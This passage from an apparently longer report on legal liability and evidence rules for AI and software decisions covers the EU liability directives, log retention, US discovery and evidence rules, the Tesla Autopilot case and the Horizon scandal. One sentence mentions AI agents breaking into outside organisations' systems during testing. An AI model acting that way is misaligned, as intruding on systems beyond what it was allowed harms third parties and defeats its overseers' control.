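Article 6 covers only death or personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people do not use for work. According to the preamble, purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. The loan applicant has lost a loan, or perhaps paid a higher interest rate elsewhere, so Article 6 would not cover her loss even if she proved conclusively that the scoring company had counted a debt she had paid off.

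If the refusal left her with depression that needed treatment, she might try to fit her case into the list as personal injury, which includes medically recognised psychological harm. She would still have to show that the scoring software was defective. The directive defines a defect as a lack of safety, not as poor performance, so a court would have to accept that the public expects credit scoring to be safe for people's mental health. The company could also argue that it supplied the bank with information, which is not a product. That argument seems weaker, since software produced the score, but it would add another dispute to a difficult claim.

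The same limit excludes most of the decisions in this report, because a rejected job applicant, or someone wrongly accused of benefit fraud as in Michigan, has usually lost money or an opportunity. The directive will help people injured by software, for example in medical devices or vehicles, much more than people whose applications it rejects.

In Europe the loan applicant's better option is Article 82 of the GDPR, which provides compensation for both financial loss and distress caused by breaches of data protection law. She would have to prove the breach, her loss and that one caused the other. A company responsible for the data can avoid liability by proving that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. Article 82 contains no presumption that eases her burden of proof when the technology is complex, so she would depend on the records and explanations she could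 obtain under Article 15.

### Logs that expire before the claim does

A claimant under the Product Liability Directive has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear. By contrast, the AI Act's minimum retention period for logs is six months.

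Suppose dosing software reaches the market on 10 January 2029, when the AI Act's logging duties apply to it, and a patient receives the wrong dose on 1 March. The companies could delete the log entry on 1 September 2029 if six months was an appropriate retention period for the system's purpose. In June 2030 another doctor realises what happened. The patient has until June 2033 to sue, but the companies could have deleted the log entry nine months before anyone suspected a mistake.

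The presumptions may not help her. Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so the company could argue that it did not fail to disclose a log it no longer had. The preamble's remark about logging does not settle the matter, because it concerns a product that cannot make logs, and this one did. She would probably have to rely on the presumption for technical complexity, or argue that six months was too short a time to keep a medical system's logs and that deleting them broke the AI Act.

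Deleting logs early is still risky for the company. If her other evidence makes a defect likely, the log may be the only evidence that could show the software was not defective. A well-advised company would therefore keep its logs for the full ten years, but the law should not leave that choice to the company.

Lenders may already have to keep logs for longer. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* reproduces a separate rule under which providers that are financial institutions must keep their logs as part of the documentation that financial services law requires. That rule would normally cover a bank that built its own scoring model, but it might not cover an independent scoring company.

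### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A second law would have covered financial loss. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) was a proposal for claims based on fault, and it applied to any kind of damage that national law recognised. It would have given a claimant several tools that the Product Liability Directive lacks:

- She could ask a court for evidence about a high-risk system before suing, if the provider or deployer had refused her request and her claim was plausible.
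- Once she had sued, the court could order others to disclose evidence too, if she had made all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant. She could have sued the bank and obtained the scoring company's records.
- The court could order companies to preserve evidence.
- If a defendant disobeyed an order to disclose or preserve evidence, the court would presume that it had breached the duty the evidence was meant to prove.

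A further presumption would have linked the breach to the system's output. For example, if the scoring company had trained its model on poor data, the court could have presumed that this affected the applicant's score of 612. She would still have had to prove that the score led to the refusal and that the refusal caused her financial loss. A recital also excluded damage from a human decision where the AI had only given information or advice. The bank would surely have relied on this exclusion by pointing to the employee who opened her file for 40 seconds.

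The proposal did not include bad logging among the breaches of the AI Act that could trigger the presumption of causation against a provider. But a defendant could avoid that presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise, and the preamble mentioned the AI Act's logs as a possible source. The proposal would therefore have rightly encouraged companies to keep good logs, since a company with them would have been safer than one without.

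The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that work on the proposal stopped until the AI Act was finished, and that Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary in May 2025. The Commission had already announced in February that it planned to drop the proposal. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) quotes the Commission's reason, "no foreseeable agreement", and notes that the proposal's prospects had been poor even before US Vice-President JD Vance criticised European AI rules in Paris that month. The Official Journal published the formal withdrawal on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). In December, Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s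 Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

On 22 October 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during testing, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability directive. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a new law that also covers testing and development. She compared AI companies to a phone charger manufacturer, which has to pay for the damage if its charger explodes in someone's house.

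On the other side, the Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari said that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and is falling behind American and Chinese developers. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal by saying that national governments were very reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He added that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, had answered that point in an interview, saying that fines under the Act may punish a company but do not compensate the victim.

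Benifei has the stronger argument in that exchange, although van Sparrentak's comparison doesn't illustrate the gap well. The Product Liability Directive covers exploding chargers, and it will also cover an AI product that sets fire to a house. The gap concerns losses such as a refused loan, and harm from systems that a company is still testing and has not put on the market. The AI Act does little for loan applicants for now, because its main duties for credit scoring do not apply until December 2027.

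A revived directive could be less ambitious than some of its supporters want. A study for Parliament in July 2025 recommended strict liability for high-risk AI, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*. This would make companies pay without proof of fault, and the governments that resisted the milder proposal would presumably resist it more. The powers to order disclosure and preservation would be easier to defend, since a company that had done nothing wrong would seldom lose a case because of them.

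### American rules on lost and machine-generated evidence

American courts look at why the evidence disappeared. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in its current form since December 2015, applies when electronic information that a party should have kept for a lawsuit is lost because the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the information cannot be restored or replaced from another source.

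If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the claimant tell the jury about the deletion. The judge may impose harsher penalties only if the party that lost the information is found to have intended to deprive the other side of it. These penalties are telling the jury to assume that the lost information was unfavourable, or deciding the whole case against that party.

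The date of an American borrower's complaint would be crucial. Suppose the scoring company deletes all logs after six months. If she complains in the eighth month and the company had no earlier reason to expect a lawsuit, Rule 37(e) does not apply. If she complains in the second month and the company forgets to switch off automatic deletion, the judge can cure the harm. For the jury to assume that the log was unfavorable to the company, she would have to prove that the company deliberately let it be deleted. If the bank has a copy, the log is not lost for the purposes of the rule, so the scoring company faces no penalty under it.

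The table compares the three sets of rules. The middle column describes the proposal that the Commission withdrew.

| What happened to the log | Product Liability Directive | AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | US federal courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider has it and disobeys an order to disclose it | Court presumes a defect | Court would have presumed a breach of duty | Penalties under a different part of Rule 37, which can include treating the disputed fact as proved |
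| The provider deleted it routinely before anyone complained | Probably no presumption from the deletion alone | No presumption from the deletion alone | No penalty, unless the provider should have expected a lawsuit |
| The provider carelessly deleted it after a complaint | Depends on national law, though the presumption for complexity may help | Presumed breach only if a court had ordered the provider to keep it | Measures to cure the harm |
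| The provider deleted it to keep it from the claimant | Depends on national law, as above | As above | Jury may or must assume it was unfavourable, or the provider loses the case |

US Rule 37(e) penalises misconduct more precisely than the EU Product Liability Directive, which depends less on the company's motives. The directive is usually better for a claimant when the company still has the evidence. If the company destroyed it deliberately and the claimant can prove intent, Rule 37(e) is clearer about the consequences.

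Another American proposal concerns machine evidence that may be wrong. In August 2025 the federal courts' rules committee published a draft Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. It would apply when a party offers a machine's conclusion without an expert witness and the conclusion would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. The evidence would have to meet the standard for expert testimony, so the party would have to show that the conclusion rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, properly applied. The draft exempts the output of simple scientific instruments.

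If the bank cites the score of 612 in court as proof that the applicant was unlikely to repay, Rule 707 would require it to show that the scoring model predicts repayment reliably. The bank would not have to show this if it only wanted to prove that the scoring company sent the score, because that is a fact about what happened, not an opinion. One objection to the rule is that judges can already demand reliability under the existing rule on experts, and that a separate rule for machine evidence might encourage parties to leave out the expert whom the other side could question.

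The public could comment on the draft rule until 16 February 2026. It is not yet in force and, under the usual timetable, could not take effect before 1 December 2027, because it must first go to the Supreme Court and Congress.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car ran through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked vehicle at about 60 miles an hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

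The car had recorded what its cameras and sensors detected before the crash. Within minutes, it sent this recording to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. A police investigator later took the car's computer to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data were corrupted. Tesla also told the families' lawyers it did not have the recording.

The lawyers had the memory in the car's Autopilot computer copied. In 2024 they gave the copy to a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years studying Tesla's software. *The Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that he quickly found the data Tesla had said it could not find. Traces in the memory also showed that the car had sent the recording to Tesla, which then located its own copy. Tesla's lawyer told the newspaper that the company had been clumsy but had not deliberately hidden anything.

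The recording helped both sides. It showed that the car had detected the parked vehicle and a person beside it, so the families could ask why the car had not stopped. The car's data also showed that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode part of the system, and Tesla blamed him alone for the crash.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found that Tesla's design was defective and its warnings inadequate. It put the families' losses at $129 million and held Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Tesla therefore owed about $43 million of that sum, plus $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said after the verdict that it would appeal.

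Under the Product Liability Directive, Tesla would have owed the families full compensation, because a third person's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's share. The directive does not provide for punitive damages, so the total would still have been much lower.

It is less certain that the directive would have produced the recording. Tesla said it had nothing to disclose, and until somebody showed that this was false, a European judge would have had no obvious reason to presume a defect. The decisive evidence was on a chip that happened to survive in a wrecked car. The loan applicant has no such chip, so she would need somebody outside the scoring company to have kept a receipt or a copy.

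A court would not have punished Tesla under Rule 37(e) for losing the recording either, because the recording was later found. The rule does not cover the years a claimant spends looking for evidence the company had all along.

### Horizon and the English presumption

The Post Office began introducing Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system into its British branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, who ran the branches, had to make up any shortfall the system reported. Hundreds were wrongly convicted of stealing between 1999 and 2015 (Morning Star, *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*). The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself.

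Fujitsu held two sets of records that could have cleared many subpostmasters. The audit data were a protected archive of each branch's transactions. The error logs described faults that Fujitsu's staff had found and what they had done about them. In *Bates v Post Office*, a civil case brought by 555 subpostmasters, the High Court examined both sets and ruled in December 2019 that the original version of Horizon had not been "remotely robust".

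The error logs recorded faults that created false shortfalls. In 2015, for example, a subpostmistress in Dalmellington, Scotland, registered one delivery of £8,000 in cash. Horizon counted it four times, so she appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu then found 112 cases of the same fault at 88 branches over the previous five years. An older bug had affected some branches for about six years before Fujitsu fixed it.

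The audit data were better than anything else available, but easy to misread. In 2012 a power or network failure interrupted a telephone bill payment at a branch in Lepton, Yorkshire, and Horizon cancelled the payment automatically. The standard extract from the archive made it look as if the subpostmaster had cancelled it, although the fuller records behind the extract showed what had happened. A Post Office analyst, Helen Rose, warned in 2013 that prosecutors might misinterpret such data. The word "batch" in Michigan's log prevented this kind of confusion.

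Fujitsu's staff could also insert transactions into a branch's accounts from their own offices. In the original version of Horizon, some of those insertions looked as if the subpostmaster had made them, so even an intact archive could show the wrong person as responsible. The Post Office denied for years that such access was possible.

Subpostmasters could not obtain either set of records directly. Fujitsu supplied audit data to the Post Office, which had an annual quota of requests and paid extra beyond it. In many cases the Post Office never requested the data. An accused subpostmaster had to request it from the Post Office, which was also the prosecutor. When the 555 claimants asked for the error log in their civil case, the Post Office first questioned whether it existed, then disputed its relevance, and then argued that it belonged to Fujitsu. Workday successfully made a similar argument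 about its customers' data, though it had better reasons.

The English law of evidence made this worse. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament abolished this requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, found it burdensome and recommended removing it. The courts then applied an older presumption that machines work correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. In theory the presumption is weak, because once a defendant produces some evidence of a fault, the prosecution must prove that the computer was reliable.

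In practice, the defendant needed the error log to produce that evidence, and the prosecutor and its supplier had the log. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, went on trial in October 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more information about problems with Horizon. Shortly before the trial, Fujitsu and Post Office staff had discussed a bug that affected about 40 branches, and a note of the discussion included a warning that the bug might affect court cases about Horizon's data. The bug was in a newer version of Horizon than the one in her case, but it was plainly relevant to whether the system could be trusted. Her lawyers did not receive the note. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

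The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in April 2021. It found that the Post Office had treated the shortfalls in Horizon's records as real losses and had in effect left the accused to prove that no money was missing. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

A group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, had by then proposed a replacement for the presumption. The party relying on a computer record would first disclose the system's known errors, security and audit reports, and change records. If those documents raised doubts, or the party could not produce them, it would have to prove that the record was reliable. The Ministry of Justice asked the public for evidence on reform between January and April 2025, but the presumption was still in place at the end of 2025.

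One argument for caution is that English courts handle many routine records, such as breath tests and bank statements, and under the old law defendants could contest them on technical grounds that had nothing to do with the truth. The proposal largely meets this concern because a supplier that keeps an error log can produce it quickly. For a complex system that one side controls, such as credit scoring, the party relying on the record should have to produce the error log before the court presumes that the system worked properly. For example, if a scoring company knew that version 4.2 of its software sometimes counted paid-off debts, the applicant should not have to discover that herself.

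The state has paid most of the compensation. *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that redress totalled more than £1.7 billion in October 2026, that 87% of claims had been settled, and that the deadline for new claims is next summer. The government is also investigating software that branches used before Horizon.

Fujitsu's liability is still unsettled. The 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, with which they had contracts, rather than Fujitsu. In January 2024 the head of Fujitsu's European business told a parliamentary committee that the company had a moral obligation to contribute, but he did not name a sum. A later committee urged the company to make an interim payment "immediately", according to Morning Star. A *Computer Weekly* headline of 11 November 2026, listed on NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*, suggests that the deadline for a contribution is close. A *Mirror* headline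 listed on the same page a day earlier said that Fujitsu was in line for another £24.8 million of public money. The police are still investigating and said at the end of November that they were focusing on 15 suspects.
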